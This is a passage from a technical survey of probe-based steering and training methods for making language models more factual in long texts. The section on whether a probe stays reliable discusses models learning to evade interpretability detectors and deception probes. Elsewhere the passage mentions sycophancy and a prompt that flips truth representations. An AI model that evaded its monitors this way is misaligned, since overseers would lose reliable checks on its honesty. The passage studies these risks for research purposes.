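All of ACT's written answers were short replies to TruthfulQA questions, and Wang and colleagues list multi-turn conversations as unexplored. ACT continuously adjusts the strength of its intervention, which suits long text better than a single error alarm because the intervention can weaken where the text seems accurate and strengthen near a doubtful name. But ACT can't remove a name the model has already written.

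### Predicting the error from the question

Backtracking would be unnecessary if the software could predict an error before the model starts writing. *FACTCHECKMATE* (Alnuhait, Kirtane and colleagues, 2024) trained a small neural network to predict, from the model's hidden states as it reads a question, whether the answer would be wrong. For Llama 2 7B on Natural Questions, the network was right 71.8% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Giving the network the answer as well raised this only to 72.8%.

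When the network predicts an error, a second network edits the hidden state of the question's last token once, before the model generates the first word of the answer. The second network was trained to move the hidden state at the end of a wrong answer towards the state at the end of the correct one. The edit is therefore specific to each question, and it adds only about 1.2% to the running time.

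GPT-4o compared edited and unedited answers on Natural Questions. With the simplest version of the method, the edited answers won at least 60% of the comparisons for every model. Over all versions, their win rate was on average 34.4% higher than the unedited model's. The abstract describes this as answers becoming 34.4% "more factual", but it doesn't mean that 34.4% more answers were correct. Alnuhait and colleagues chose this measure because exact matching with the correct answer didn't capture the improvement. In their example, the correct answer is "May 2024", the unedited model says "2025" and the edited one says "May". The edited answer is closer, but a fact-checker would be unlikely to count it as correct. The paper doesn't report how many wrong answers became fully correct.

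The first network may also be detecting difficult questions. Alnuhait and colleagues argue against this by showing that a classifier trained on the model's initial word vectors does no better than chance. But those vectors don't encode how the words combine, so the deeper layers could still represent how obscure a subject is. Mistaking difficulty for error hardly matters for a short question, but a biography of an obscure person still contains many correct facts, and one prediction for the whole text can't separate them from the errors.

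The tests used short answers partly because the first wrong token in a short answer marks where the error begins. Alnuhait and colleagues note that this point is hard to locate in summaries and dialogue. A version for long texts would have to make a new prediction before each claim, treating everything written so far as the question. Deciding whether to intervene from the question alone lowered FASB's combined score by 8 points, which suggests using the answer as well, though FASB's probes weren't trained to decide from the question alone.

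### Reading the hidden state but changing the choice of word

In *Enhancing Language Model Factuality via Activation-Based Confidence Calibration and Guided Decoding*, Liu, Fatahi Bayat and Wang (2024) leave the hidden states unchanged and use them to choose between words. Their probe, ActCab, estimates how likely an answer is to be correct from the average of the answer's last-layer hidden states. They trained it on the model's own answers and designed the labels so that answers rated 70% likely to be correct would be right about 70% of the time.

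CoDec, their decoding method, applies this probe one token ahead. It takes the seven most probable next tokens, runs each through the model and scores it as

score = 0.3 × token probability + 0.7 × confidence

CoDec chooses the token with the highest score. Liu and colleagues illustrate this with the question of where the Pilgrims first landed. If "Plymouth" has a probability of 0.6 and a confidence of 0.3, while the correct answer, "Provincetown", has a probability of 0.2 and a confidence of 0.6, their scores are 0.39 and 0.48, so CoDec writes "Provincetown". After completing the answer, CoDec keeps it only if ActCab gives it higher confidence than it gives the model's ordinary answer.

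This method solves the problem of detecting errors too late in a different way. It checks the hidden state that follows a candidate word before adding the word to the text. This makes generation about 15% slower.

CoDec helped far more with myths than with ordinary facts. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common myths, Llama 2 7B's combined score rose from 27.5% to 41.1%. Liu and colleagues also tested three models on written answers to four sets of factual questions, and the table shows accuracy for two of them.

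| Questions | Llama 2 7B: unedited | ITI | CoDec | Llama 3 8B: unedited | ITI | CoDec |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 32.8 | 29.2 | 35.0 | 38.4 | 32.5 | 38.7 |
| SciQ (science) | 64.8 | 62.9 | 63.9 | 72.6 | 68.2 | 72.5 |
| TriviaQA | 68.9 | 66.4 | 69.9 | 73.7 | 61.3 | 74.5 |
| WikiQA | 23.1 | 16.4 | 23.1 | 25.9 | 15.0 | 26.3 |

CoDec gained an average of 0.3 points across all three models and four datasets. ITI lowered accuracy in all twelve comparisons, by about 5 points on average. ITI did better in Li and colleagues' tests on Natural Questions and TriviaQA, where the model only had to choose between answers. Liu and colleagues used wrong answers sampled from the models to fit ITI, and suggest that labeling errors may have hurt it. Still, the facts these datasets test are closer to what a biography contains than myths are.

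They attribute the weak results on SciQ to the model not knowing the answers. When asked which group has about 6,200 known species, the model answered "mammals" without CoDec and "birds" with it, which they count as a failure. Choosing among seven tokens can't help if none of them begins a right answer.

CoDec was tested on answers of a phrase or a sentence. Liu and colleagues left paragraphs for later because a paragraph contains several claims. Averaging confidence over a paragraph would mix right and wrong claims, so CoDec would have to make its final comparison with the ordinary answer sentence by sentence.

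### Diffusion models revise before they commit

Diffusion language models, a newer kind of model, revise their predictions as they generate text. They start from a row of blank positions, predict all of them at once, keep the most confident predictions and redo the rest. *TRACESTEER* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses each round of predictions to compute a new steering vector for the next round. A second small network sets the vector's strength, based on how uncertain the predictions were and how far generation has progressed.

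The tests don't include longer text. On 122 TruthfulQA questions, the combined score rose from 40.3% to 51.3% for the model LLaDA-8B and from 34.7% to 48.7% for Dream-7B, while a fixed vector raised it only to 42.2% and 40.4%. Replacing the adjustable strength with a constant lowered LLaDA-8B's truth rate from 57.4% to 45.9%, below the unedited model's 49.2%. The models finalized their answers in blocks of four tokens, so they could revise a name within the current block but not one from the previous sentence.

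### What a long text would require

To work on a page of text, each method needs a way to act on several separate errors, a limit on how much it rewrites, and a rule for facts the model doesn't have. The table shows how the published versions handle these.

| Method | Can act on several errors | Rewriting | If the model lacks the fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| FASB | No, stops checking after one alarm | Once, from ten tokens back | Steers the rest of the answer |
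| ACT | Yes, adjusts at every token | None | Pushes harder |
| FactCheckmate | No, edits once before the answer | None | Edits the state anyway |
| CoDec | Yes, scores every token | None; can fall back on the ordinary answer | Picks one of seven tokens |
| TRACESTEER | Yes, adjusts at every round | Only within four tokens | Steers anyway |

FASB is the easiest to adapt for repeated alarms. The published version keeps steering after the first alarm, so if that alarm comes within the first 50 tokens, as it did on TruthfulQA, at least 92% of a 650-token biography would be steered. The software could instead stop steering once the model has passed the flagged point, then resume checking. The key-value cache would still hold entries from the steered tokens, and nobody has measured how much they affect the rest of the text.

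Rewriting only a few tokens after each alarm would add little work. With the better probes from Obeso and colleagues, a text with 45 correct entities and 5 wrong ones would set off about eight alarms. Rewriting ten tokens each time would add 80 tokens, or 12% of a 650-token text. Restarting from the beginning worked slightly better on short answers but would be far too slow for long texts. With an alarm every 50 tokens, from token 50 to token 600, the model would have to discard and rewrite 3,900 tokens, six times the length of the text.

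The software also has to check each rewrite, and FASB's own probes can't do this reliably while the edit is on. Its steering direction is the probe's weight vector, so the edit changes the number that the probe computes from

θ·x to θ·(x + rθ) = θ·x + r‖θ‖²

The probe's estimate of truth therefore rises no matter what the model writes. A fairer check would be to run the new text through the unedited model or use a separate probe.

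Even with a fair check, repeated attempts are risky when the model lacks the fact. Suppose a probe catches 70% of wrong entities and the model writes a different wrong date each time. If the probe's misses are independent, it flags all three of three attempts only 34% of the time (0.7³). In the other 66% of cases, the software accepts a wrong date. More attempts would raise that share. A long-text method should therefore allow very few rewrites and then leave the detail out, mark it as uncertain, or look it up. Leaving it out also removes a correct claim whenever the alarm was false.

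## Steering summaries and other long responses

Researchers have tested FASB, ACT and similar methods only on short answers, but they have steered longer responses for other purposes, such as changing the tone of a summary. These experiments with longer responses show whether an edit keeps working over many sentences and how it affects the prose. In one experiment, people also counted how often the steered text contradicted its source.

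### Tone, topic and reading level in summaries

Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2026), in *Beyond Multiple Choice*, tested steering vectors on free-form summaries because earlier evaluations had mostly used multiple-choice questions and toy tasks. They steered topic, sentiment, toxicity and readability. The models summarised chat conversations in one sentence, news articles in three and scientific papers in ten. Even the longest summaries were limited to 300 tokens, or about 230 words. The thirteen models came from the Llama 3, Qwen 3 and Gemma 3 families and had between 0.6 and 70 billion parameters.

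Each steering vector was the difference between two mean hidden states. For sentiment, Braun and colleagues used 100 pairs of sentences, each with one positive and one negative sentence on the same subject. They tried intervention strengths from −5 to 5. A strength of 1 adds the full vector to the hidden state, and a negative strength moves the state in the opposite direction.

They judged the prose by how predictable and repetitive it was, and by how closely its words and meaning matched those of human-written summaries. None of these measures would reveal that a summary had one name wrong. They also had a language model, GPT-5 mini, rate a sample of the summaries from 0 to 1 on qualities that included faithfulness to the source.

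| Strength | Faithfulness | Fluency | Simplicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.68 | 0.38 | 0.06 |
| −1.5 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.14 |
| −1 | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.17 |
| 0 | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| 1.5 | 0.84 | 0.69 | 0.94 |
| 2 | 0.69 | 0.45 | 0.84 |

Simplicity ratings closely track steering strength, so these summaries were presumably steered for readability. Strengths up to 1 give nearly all the control with little loss of quality. Going from 1 to 1.5 adds almost no control, while faithfulness and fluency fall sharply. By these ratings, the substantial loss of quality starts below 2, the threshold Braun and colleagues give.

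Other properties needed stronger steering. Shifting Gemma 12B's average sentiment by 0.5 on a scale from −1 to 1 took a strength of about 1.5. Toxic language typically appeared only above 2, probably because safety training had taught the models to avoid it. By that point the text was already deteriorating, and at a strength of 5, one model just repeated a swear word.

These numbers don't carry over to other studies. According to *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026), a Gemma model became incoherent in most cases at a strength of 50 when steered at every output token, and at a strength of 3 when the prompt's tokens were steered too.

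The sentiment result is encouraging in one respect because a direction learned from single sentences worked on longer text. The ready-made ITI edit produced no similar gain on biographies.

### Prompting, steering and both together

The obvious alternative to steering is to ask for the desired property in the prompt. On Llama 1B, the average sentiment of news summaries was −0.08 with a neutral prompt and 0.27 with a prompt asking for optimistic viewpoints. Steering with a neutral prompt gave 0.20 at a strength of 1 and 0.79 at a strength of 2. Braun and colleagues found that steering gave more control than prompting on small models and about the same on large ones. Prompting had hardly any effect on text quality.

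Combining steering with prompting gave the most control. With a matching prompt, Gemma 12B reached a sentiment of about ±0.5 at a steering strength of only 0.5. Braun and colleagues therefore recommend combining the two at moderate strengths, although the combination can also increase the damage at higher strengths.

They also tried a state-dependent version that skips the edit at any token whose hidden state is already beyond the average for the desired property. On Gemma 4B, this damaged the text less but also weakened control. They suggest that earlier edits had already shifted the context far enough, so further edits mainly pushed the hidden states outside their usual range.

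### False statements that fit the tone

Braun and colleagues also had people check summaries of 25 news articles for contradictions with the source. The table gives the number of contradictions in each set of 25 summaries.

| Model and steered property | Strength −1.5 | Unsteered | Strength 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B, sentiment | 10 | 4 | 9 |
| Llama 1B, readability | 7 | 4 | 5 |
| Llama 8B, sentiment | 3 | 1 | 4 |
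| Llama 8B, readability | 2 | 1 | 1 |

Across both models, steering for sentiment produced 26 contradictions in 100 summaries, compared with 5 in 50 without steering. Steering for readability produced 15 in 100, a difference that could easily be chance. The rise on the larger model alone could also be chance. The checkers counted contradictions, so they may have missed invented details that the article neither supports nor contradicts. They didn't check summaries that combined steering with a matching prompt, so it's unclear whether this recommended combination does less harm to accuracy.

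Braun and colleagues attribute the pattern to a conflict between the vector and the source, because a model steered to be cheerful about bad news has to make something up. In one example, the article is about the airline Finnair, which had wrongly claimed that it didn't fly over Ukraine. The unsteered Llama 1B wrote that people criticised the airline, while the version steered towards positive sentiment wrote that Finnair "was praised for its efforts to reassure passengers". But the steered summary also says Finnair expressed sympathy to Singapore Airlines, although the aircraft lost over Ukraine belonged to Malaysia Airlines. That mistake doesn't make the summary more positive, so the conflict may not explain every error.

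An edit to hidden states improves accuracy only if it corrects more errors than it introduces. Standard benchmarks may not reveal the damage an edit does. *Steering at the Source* (2026) steered Qwen2.5-7B towards various personality traits and found that the coherence of its writing could collapse in ways that tests of knowledge and fluency didn't predict.

### How long the effect lasts

The summary scores are averages over whole texts, so they can't show whether the last sentence was steered as effectively as the first. *VERS* (2026) measured this in models that reason at length before answering. It added a vector at about 36 paragraph breaks per answer to suppress expressions of doubt. This removed 99% to 100% of the doubt that a detector found, at every position up to the 50th paragraph. Random vectors of the same length, added in the same places, changed little. The steered text also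 became less repetitive.

So steering can stay effective over a long answer without ruining the text. But *VERS* edited hidden states only at paragraph breaks, whereas ITI edits them at every token, so ITI's side effects could still build up, especially over several turns of a conversation.

### Choosing attention heads from whole responses

ITI chooses attention heads by probing the last token of a finished answer. In *Surgical Activation Steering via Generative Causal Mediation*, Sankaranarayanan, Zur and colleagues (2026) instead choose the heads that most affect the probability of an entire response. Their method, Generative Causal Mediation (GCM), uses pairs of prompts that differ in one word but lead to very different replies. For refusal, the user asks for instructions to plant a flower or a bomb. For sycophancy, the user loves or hates a haiku and asks for a critique. For style, the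 system prompt specifies prose or verse. Each task has 50 pairs, with 128-token responses.

For the style task, the selection works as follows:

1. The model answers a question such as "What is time?" once in prose and once in verse.
2. The software records each attention head's output as the model reads the verse prompt.
3. The model reads the prose prompt again, but the software replaces one head's output with the recorded value.
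4. The software computes how probable the two saved responses are after this change, and scores the head as log P(verse response) − log P(prose response).
5. It repeats this for every head and every pair, then keeps the heads with the highest scores.

Without any replacement, if the log probabilities are −210 for the verse and −150 for the prose, the score is the difference, −60. If replacing head A's output changes them to −195 and −160, A's score is −35. If replacing head B's output changes them to −209 and −150, B's score is −59, so A ranks higher. A response's log probability is the sum of its tokens' log probabilities, so a head can rank highly by having a small effect on many tokens. A probe on the last token may miss such a head.

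Sankaranarayanan and colleagues steered the model by editing the chosen heads only at the prompt's tokens. They didn't repeat the edit as the model wrote its long responses, so these experiments don't test whether repeated edits accumulate.

A language model judged each response, and steering counted as successful only if the response got top marks for showing the intended property, staying on topic and being fluent. The next table shows the success rates for difference-of-means steering, averaged over three models with 10.7 to 14 billion parameters.

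| Task | Heads chosen by GCM (%) | By probes (%) | At random (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing harmless requests | 42 | 31 | 22 |
| Giving more critical feedback | 76 | 67 | 59 |
| Writing in verse | 36 | 15 | 14 |

The rates are low partly because they average over 120 combinations of strength and number of heads, many of them unsuitable. With the best strength for each method, editing 5% of the heads in Qwen1.5-14B produced refusals in 90% of cases when GCM selected the heads and 56% when probes did. Editing every head produced refusals in 94%, so careful selection matters mainly when editing only a few heads. But probes did better than GCM at producing verse (30% compared with 16%) when the intervention replaced the heads' outputs with a scaled average instead of adding a vector.

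All these tests used the prompts that Sankaranarayanan and colleagues had built the vectors from. On new prompts, the sycophancy vectors succeeded only 10% to 30% of the time, although many settings had reached nearly 100% on the original haikus. The refusal and verse vectors transferred better, succeeding up to 80% of the time.

None of the three marks covers accuracy. Adapting GCM to factuality would also be difficult, because it needs a prompt that reliably produces the desired response. "Respond in verse" does this for style, but no instruction can make a model write correct dates it hasn't learned. Prompting for deliberate mistakes would probably identify heads involved in lying. One variant of GCM needs no contrasting prompt, because it switches off each head and measures the effect on two responses, which could be a correct biography and a copy with altered facts. But that variant's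 average success rate on the existing tasks was 26%, compared with 34% for probes.

### One style, many facts

These results don't automatically extend to factual errors, because a style is one property of a whole text, while each fact is separate. A vector that makes cheerful words more likely is as useful in the tenth sentence as in the first. But correcting Marie Curie's prize dates means changing 1905 to 1903 and 1912 to 1911. The same vector can do both only if it makes the model more likely to use correct dates it already encodes.

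A style or a refusal also tends to continue once it has begun. In *One Token Can Be Enough* (2026), an edit to the prompt's last token made a model begin with "Sorry", and it then continued the refusal without further steering. *A Coin Flip Per Token* (2026) reports that steering a random fraction of the tokens had most of the effect of steering all of them, both in reducing toxicity and in expressing emotions. Factual accuracy doesn't carry forward in this way. Zhao and colleagues found that a planted error in a biography's first sentence hardly affected the accuracy of the rest, so a correction there would presumably do little either. If steering skips the token where the model chooses a date, the date may also stay wrong.

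*What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) offers some indirect support for this distinction, though it tested role-play rather than factual accuracy. Steering worked at least as well as prompting for personality traits, but clearly worse than prompting for imitating public figures, which requires specific knowledge.

### Guessing as a general tendency

The contrast is less clear if many errors come from a general willingness to guess. Suppose a biography contains 20 claims that the model knows well, of which 19 are correct, and 10 guesses, of which 4 are correct. Its factual precision is 77%. If steering made the model leave out all the guesses, precision would rise to 95%, and the steering vector would not need to encode specific facts such as dates. The biography would also lose the four correct guesses, much as ITI removed some correct claims in several earlier tests. Such steering works only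 if the model's hidden states distinguish guesses from knowledge.

Some evidence suggests that such tendencies can be steered. *VERS* shows that a model's expressions of doubt can be suppressed throughout a long answer, though a factuality method might instead need to strengthen them where the model is unsure. *Steering at the Source* treats hallucination as a single personality trait. *Gated Activation Steering for Reducing Sycophancy & Hallucination in Medical Question Answering* (2026) also treats it as a general behaviour, with its own attention heads and directions.

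A general tendency such as sycophancy can make a specific answer wrong. *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (2026) found that the heads most associated with sycophancy in Gemma 3 focus on the later part of a dialogue, including the user's disagreement. Steering these heads may help the model keep an initially correct answer. Similarly, in one of Sankaranarayanan and colleagues' samples, the unsteered model praised a haiku's "5-7-5 syllable pattern", although its lines have two, five and five syllables. The model steered to be more critical didn't make this claim, but nobody counted how often steering removed such errors or added new ones.

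## Using hidden-state signals to train models for long-form factuality

Probes can find many of the wrong claims in long texts, but steering with this signal has only sometimes made the writing more accurate. Researchers can also use the signal in training. They score a model's text with probes and adjust the weights so that the model tends to write higher-scoring text. The trained model then needs no steering vector.

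*Features as Rewards*, a February 2026 paper from the interpretability company Goodfire, does this with reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task several times, each attempt gets a score, and training makes the higher-scoring attempts more likely.

### From a doubtful claim to a reward

The Goodfire team had Gemma-3-12B-IT, an open Google model, answer about 21,000 prompts four times each. The prompts came from Obeso and colleagues' extension of LongFact. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a more capable Google model, extracted nearly five million claims from the answers and checked them with web search. It classified 65% of the claims as supported and 23% as unsupported, and couldn't classify the rest as either.

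The team then trained four probes on the original model's hidden states. The first marks where each claim begins and ends, and the second estimates whether the claim is wrong. If the estimate is 0.7 or higher, the software shows the claim to the model in a separate context. The model then decides whether to keep, withdraw or correct the claim, and writes a short repair that could follow it in the text.

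Before training, the model kept 39% of the claims that Gemini had labeled unsupported, withdrew 13% and tried to correct 48%. Only 15% of the corrections worked, compared with 69% of the withdrawals.

The other two probes score the repairs, one for corrections and one for withdrawals. They learned from Gemini's verdicts on about 630,000 repairs. The original model checks the form of each repair, and the reward follows these rules:

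- An illegible or badly formatted repair gets −0.2.
- A vague repair, or one that doesn't do what the model said it would do, gets 0.
- A correction gets the probe's probability p that it fixed the error, kept between 0.1 and 0.95. If the correction is less specific than it should be, the limit is 0.65.
- A withdrawal gets 0.65 × (p − λ), with p − λ kept between 0.1 and 0.95.

λ starts at zero and rises when withdrawals make up more than 40% of the repairs, which stops the model from withdrawing everything. With λ at zero, a withdrawal that the probe rates at 0.8 gets a reward of 0.52. Trying a correction is better only if the probe is likely to rate it above 0.52, so the model learns to correct what it can correct accurately and withdraw the rest.

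Asking the model to rate its own repairs works less well than using the probes. When the untrained model wrote 256 repairs per claim, choosing among them with the probes resolved 34% of the errors that the detection probe had caught, while using the model's own ratings resolved 22%. In an earlier version of the project, training on such ratings made the model hallucinate more. Computing rewards with the probes for 300 training steps cost about $3,800, and the team estimates that Gemini's web searches would have cost at least $344,000. The comparison excludes the cost of the labels used to train the probes.

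At test time, the software finds the first doubtful claim, inserts the model's repair after it and lets the model continue writing. In the best-scoring version, the model writes 32 repairs for each claim. The software keeps the repairs that take the most common action and uses the probe to pick the best of them.

### Where the 58% comes from

Gemini graded answers to 999 new prompts on biographies, medicine, law and references. The table shows averages over three runs. Its third column uses the paper's formula, which subtracts errors that repairs fixed and adds correct claims they spoiled.

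| Set-up | Wrong claims written per answer | Wrong claims left after repairs | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 17.5 | 17.5 | – |
| Original model with inserted repairs | 13.0 | 12.0 | 31% |
| Trained model alone | 15.8 | 15.8 | 10% |
| Trained model with inserted repairs | 9.7 | 7.6 | 57% |
| The same, choosing from 32 repairs | 9.6 | 7.4 | 58% |

The paper's main result, a 58% reduction in hallucinations, depends on running the probes alongside the trained model. On its own, the trained model reduces hallucinations by 10%. Training rewards only the repairs, so this improvement in the first draft is a by-product. The original model with probes and repairs reduces hallucinations by 31%.

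Repairs account for only part of the drop in errors. In the best version, the model corrects about 1.2 wrong claims per answer and withdraws 1.9, but the repairs also spoil 0.9 correct claims. About 8 more of the original errors never appear in the text. Most of these disappear only when the software inserts repairs, probably because a model that has just admitted a mistake becomes more careful. The original model also made 26% fewer errors when its text contained repairs, although only about a fifth of those repairs worked. Zhao and colleagues found that a planted error hardly affected the rest of a biography, but an openly admitted error apparently does affect the text that follows.

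The number of wrong claims per answer fell from 17.5 to 9.6, while the total number of claims fell only from 63.6 to 59.1, so the improvement doesn't come mainly from making fewer claims. This is a better tradeoff between accuracy and the number of claims than ITI achieved in most of its tests on biographies.

However, the grading of repairs is sometimes generous. A withdrawn claim stays on the page, followed by a disclaimer. In one sample, the model wrote that the European Commission had blocked a merger between Siemens and Alstom in 2005, then said it wasn't aware of such a decision that year. Gemini counted this as a successful withdrawal, although the reader never learns that the right year is 2019. Some "corrections" only replace a made-up detail with something vaguer. After inventing a 2010 paper, the model pointed to "numerous studies" instead, which counted as fixing the error.

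The probe caught 56% of the wrong claims in these answers. The model corrected 22% of the caught claims, withdrew 36% and handled 42% badly. In one example of bad handling, the model had invented a businessman in its account of *Eisner v. Macomber*, a real US Supreme Court case. Instead of withdrawing the claim about him, it denied that the case existed.

Training also made the model too ready to abandon claims that the probe flagged. When the probe wrongly flagged a correct claim, the original model kept the claim 37% of the time, but the trained model almost never did. This happened because the model got no reward for keeping a claim, and the reward probes were trained only on repairs to unsupported claims. On Gemma, this loses less than one correct claim per answer. The loss would matter more for a model that makes few errors, since more of the flags would be wrong.

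Goodfire says in its announcement of *Features as Rewards* that the method has no off-target effects. The trained model scored within a point of the original on nine of ten standard benchmarks and fell from 69.2% to 67.2% on the tenth, MMLU. But the original model scored only 23.3% on MATH in this test, compared with the 83.8% that Google reports, so the test might fail to detect a loss of ability. Gemini preferred the trained model's answers in 50.9% of blind comparisons.

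Reinforcement learning was also more effective than fine-tuning the model to imitate the team's labelled repairs, which gave a 39% reduction with inserted repairs and no improvement in the first draft. The team evaluated only one fine-tuning run.

### Letting a probe choose the training texts

*The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025) uses a simpler method, using a probe to select the claims a model should learn from. The researchers asked three models with about 7 billion parameters (Mistral, Gemma and Llama 2 Chat) to write about people, the plots of books and films, and medical terms. They split the texts into atomic claims, removed the doubtful ones and had another model join the rest into new texts. Then they fine-tuned each model on its own filtered texts.

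They compared two main filters. The external filter kept a claim if a checking model, MiniCheck, found support for it in the subject's Wikipedia article. The internal filter used a linear probe on the model's hidden state at the end of each claim. They trained the probe on MiniCheck's labels for claims about a few hundred other subjects, so even the internal filter needed some outside checking. A third filter picked claims at random. For comparison, they also trained each model on Wikipedia text itself.

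The next table gives factual precision in percent, averaged over the three models.

| Topic | Unmodified | Wikipedia text | Own text, random filter | Own text, external filter | Own text, probe filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | 28.9 | 41.3 | 46.3 | 62.6 | 68.2 |
| Plots | 29.9 | 27.2 | 45.7 | 59.2 | 60.8 |
| Medical terms | 37.1 | 49.9 | 43.4 | 57.8 | 64.9 |

The probe filter beat the external filter for every model and topic, by 0.1 to 7.9 points, although the training texts it selected contained more false claims. The choice of grader can't easily explain this, because MiniCheck was used for both the external filter and the grading, which should have favoured the external filter. The researchers suggest that training a model on correct facts it hasn't already learned teaches it to make claims about other things it hasn't learned. Training on Wikipedia plots even lowered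 the average precision.

Another explanation is that the probe selects safer claims. In biographies, claims that only the probe accepted tended to be shorter and less detailed than those only MiniCheck accepted. The researchers gave all the training texts for a subject the same number of claims, but this doesn't control how specific the claims are.

All the trained models lost a lot of content, partly because this control cut every text to the number of claims that survived the strictest filter. With the probe filter, Mistral's biographies shrank from 63 claims to 10.5. Multiplying these counts by precision shows that correct claims fell from about 19 to 8, and wrong ones from about 44 to 2.5. Mistral also declined 29% of the requests, compared with 1% before. Random filtering raised its precision from 29.6% to 53.4%, so about half of the 47-point gain with the probe filter came without any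 selection for truth.

The effect carries over to other topics. After training on plots with the probe filter, Mistral had 68.6% precision on biographies, although it declined to answer 44.5% of the requests. The probe's advantage over the external filter was often smaller in these tests, and the external filter did better for Llama 2 on medical terms.

### Changing the weights instead of adding a vector

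Both papers use the same kind of signal as steering, but they use it to change the model's weights instead of its activations. ITI adds the same vector to a date as to a comma, whereas the effect of changed weights depends on the text. The model can therefore learn to hedge about an obscure person's birthplace and write everything else as before.

Training also lets the model learn from its own long answers. *Features as Rewards* trains the model on claims from its current texts and penalizes it for moving far from the original model. A steering vector whose strength was set on short answers has no such check.

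The measured drift is small. On the trained model's own answers, its next-token predictions diverged from the original model's by 0.015 nats per token inside correct claims and 0.019 inside wrong ones. At that rate, the divergence over 400 tokens would total 6 to 7.5 nats, compared with the 160 estimated earlier for ITI on LLaMA-7B. This comparison is rough because the models and texts differ and the new figures cover only the tokens of factual claims. The gain is also small, since the new weights alone remove only 10% of the errors. A fair comparison would train and steer the same model, but the paper has no steering baseline.

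The inserted repairs can still cause distortion to build up, because the model was never trained to write after one. About 3% of the answers went off course. Asked about *Silverthorne Lumber Co. v. United States*, another real Supreme Court case, the model correctly retracted a claim it had invented about a raid on a logging operation. Later it said it had never heard of the case, then alternated between describing it and retracting the descriptions.

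### Whether the probe stays reliable

A model can learn to score well on a probe without becoming more accurate. *Goodfire and Training on Interpretability*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes the general worry that if developers penalise the "bad thoughts" a detector finds, the model may learn to have the same thoughts in a form the detector misses.

The Goodfire team tried to prevent this by running the reward probes on a frozen copy of the original model. If the probes had used the trained model's own hidden states, training could have raised the score by changing those states without making the text more accurate. With a frozen copy, the score can change only if the text does. The model could still learn to write text that the probes overrate, such as a false correction in a confident style.

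The results suggest that the model mostly learned to correct its errors rather than just raise its probe scores. Gemini graded the final repairs using web search, independently of those scores. When the model made one repair per claim and no repairs were inserted into the text, the share of caught errors it resolved rose from 17% to 52% during training. The reward probes also chose equally good repairs whether they used the trained model's hidden states or the original model's. But Gemini had also labelled the probes' training data, using the same prompts, so the model may have learned some of Gemini's mistakes. The team checked over 500 examples by hand but did not report an error rate.

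The detection probe was never a training target, and it still worked after training. It caught 62% of the original model's errors and 61% of the trained model's. With inserted repairs, it caught 62% and 56%, respectively. The remaining errors may have been harder to detect to begin with, or training may have made them slightly less visible to the probe. The paper acknowledges that with more training, evading the probes could eventually become easier than learning to be accurate.

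Results from other studies are mixed. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) cites evidence that a probe fitted before training stays largely reliable when its score is part of the reward, as long as no gradient passes through the probe. With such a gradient, training would directly adjust the model's hidden states to improve the score. The paper also cites a finding that reinforcement learning can rotate the direction that a probe uses while leaving the information intact. A steering vector from before training might then no longer work, even if a newly fitted probe would.

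Probes can also fail when they are not part of the training objective. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) reports that, after reinforcement learning that did not use them, deception probes scored an average AUC of 0.376 outside their own domain, which is worse than guessing. In the paper's own tests, truth probes trained only on compliant answers scored near zero, but probes trained on both compliant and deceptive answers scored 1.000. The models still represented the truth, but the probes trained only on compliant answers had learned something that only coincided with it.

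A high internal score may also have little to do with success even before any training. *When Internal Feedback Goodharts* ranked a simulated robot's possible actions by features of the model's internal activations. The selected actions scored much higher on those features, but the robot didn't succeed more often. The experiment involved no training, so the model could not have learned to raise its score without choosing better actions.

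Safety researchers also disagree about whether developers should train on internal signals at all. *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* argues that the technique could plausibly help make advanced AI safer and that not studying it would be a mistake. A reply to that post objects to selling the technique to frontier companies, arguing that interpretability should remain a "held-out test set for alignment". For factuality, developers can keep an independent test by checking claims against outside sources, as long as they use a different checker from the one that trained the probes.

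### Results without hidden states

Methods that never read hidden states also do well on long texts. Chen and colleagues used reinforcement learning with web checks of each claim, which raised both precision and the number of correct claims. It cut Llama-3.1-8B's wrong claims from 22.1 to 10.8 per answer. The main version rewarded precision and a judge's comparison with the original answer, but not the number of correct claims. Rewarding that number too raised correct claims from 29.0 to 44.2 per answer and wrong ones from 10.8 to 17.0, but GPT-4o then preferred the original model's answers more often than not. Luo and colleagues instead taught models to label each step of their reasoning as reliable or unreliable and to base the answer on the reliable steps. This raised Llama-3.1-8B's VeriScore F1 from 61.5 to 71.8, compared with 68.0 when they used reinforcement learning with a VeriScore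 reward. On Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, that reward brought no gain, while their method added 2.6 and 3.5 points, and further training on a stronger model's predictions added more. The Qwen answers also became 56% to 63% shorter. The models, prompts and graders differ too much for a ranking, but without probes at test time, Chen and colleagues' model made about half as many errors as before training, while Goodfire's made only 10% fewer.

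## How the direction for factuality changes during a conversation

Stacey and colleagues found that the direction separating true statements from false ones changes from one dataset to another. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* that it can also change within a single conversation. They replayed two conversations to Gemma 3 27B. By the end, a probe still ranked answers to general science questions correctly, but ranked false answers about the conversation's topic above true ones.

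### Comparing both answers to a question

Lampinen and colleagues at Google DeepMind had a language model write yes/no questions and then rewrite each one so that the opposite answer was correct. Otherwise, a probe could do well just by recognising the word "yes". Generic questions cover basic science ("Can sound travel through the vacuum of space?") and the model's identity ("Are you a large language model?"). Each conversation also has its own questions on its topic.

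Each question was given to the model twice, once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No", and the hidden state was recorded at the answer token. The scores therefore measure how the model represents an answer, even one it would never have given itself. The probe was a logistic regression trained on 90% of the generic questions.

The first probe was trained only on questions with no conversation before them. In one test, the user announced that it was opposite day, and the next two exchanges contained deliberately wrong answers. The probe then scored false answers to new science questions higher than true ones. A direction for ethical and unethical answers flipped in the same way.

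The probe had probably learned which answer the model was supposed to give, which is normally the true one. *The Truth Was Never Gone* describes the same ambiguity in probes trained only on compliant answers. Lampinen and colleagues therefore added opposite-day versions of the generic questions to the training data, so that the direction had to separate true answers from false ones whether or not the model was playing opposite day. Their main results use this more robust direction.

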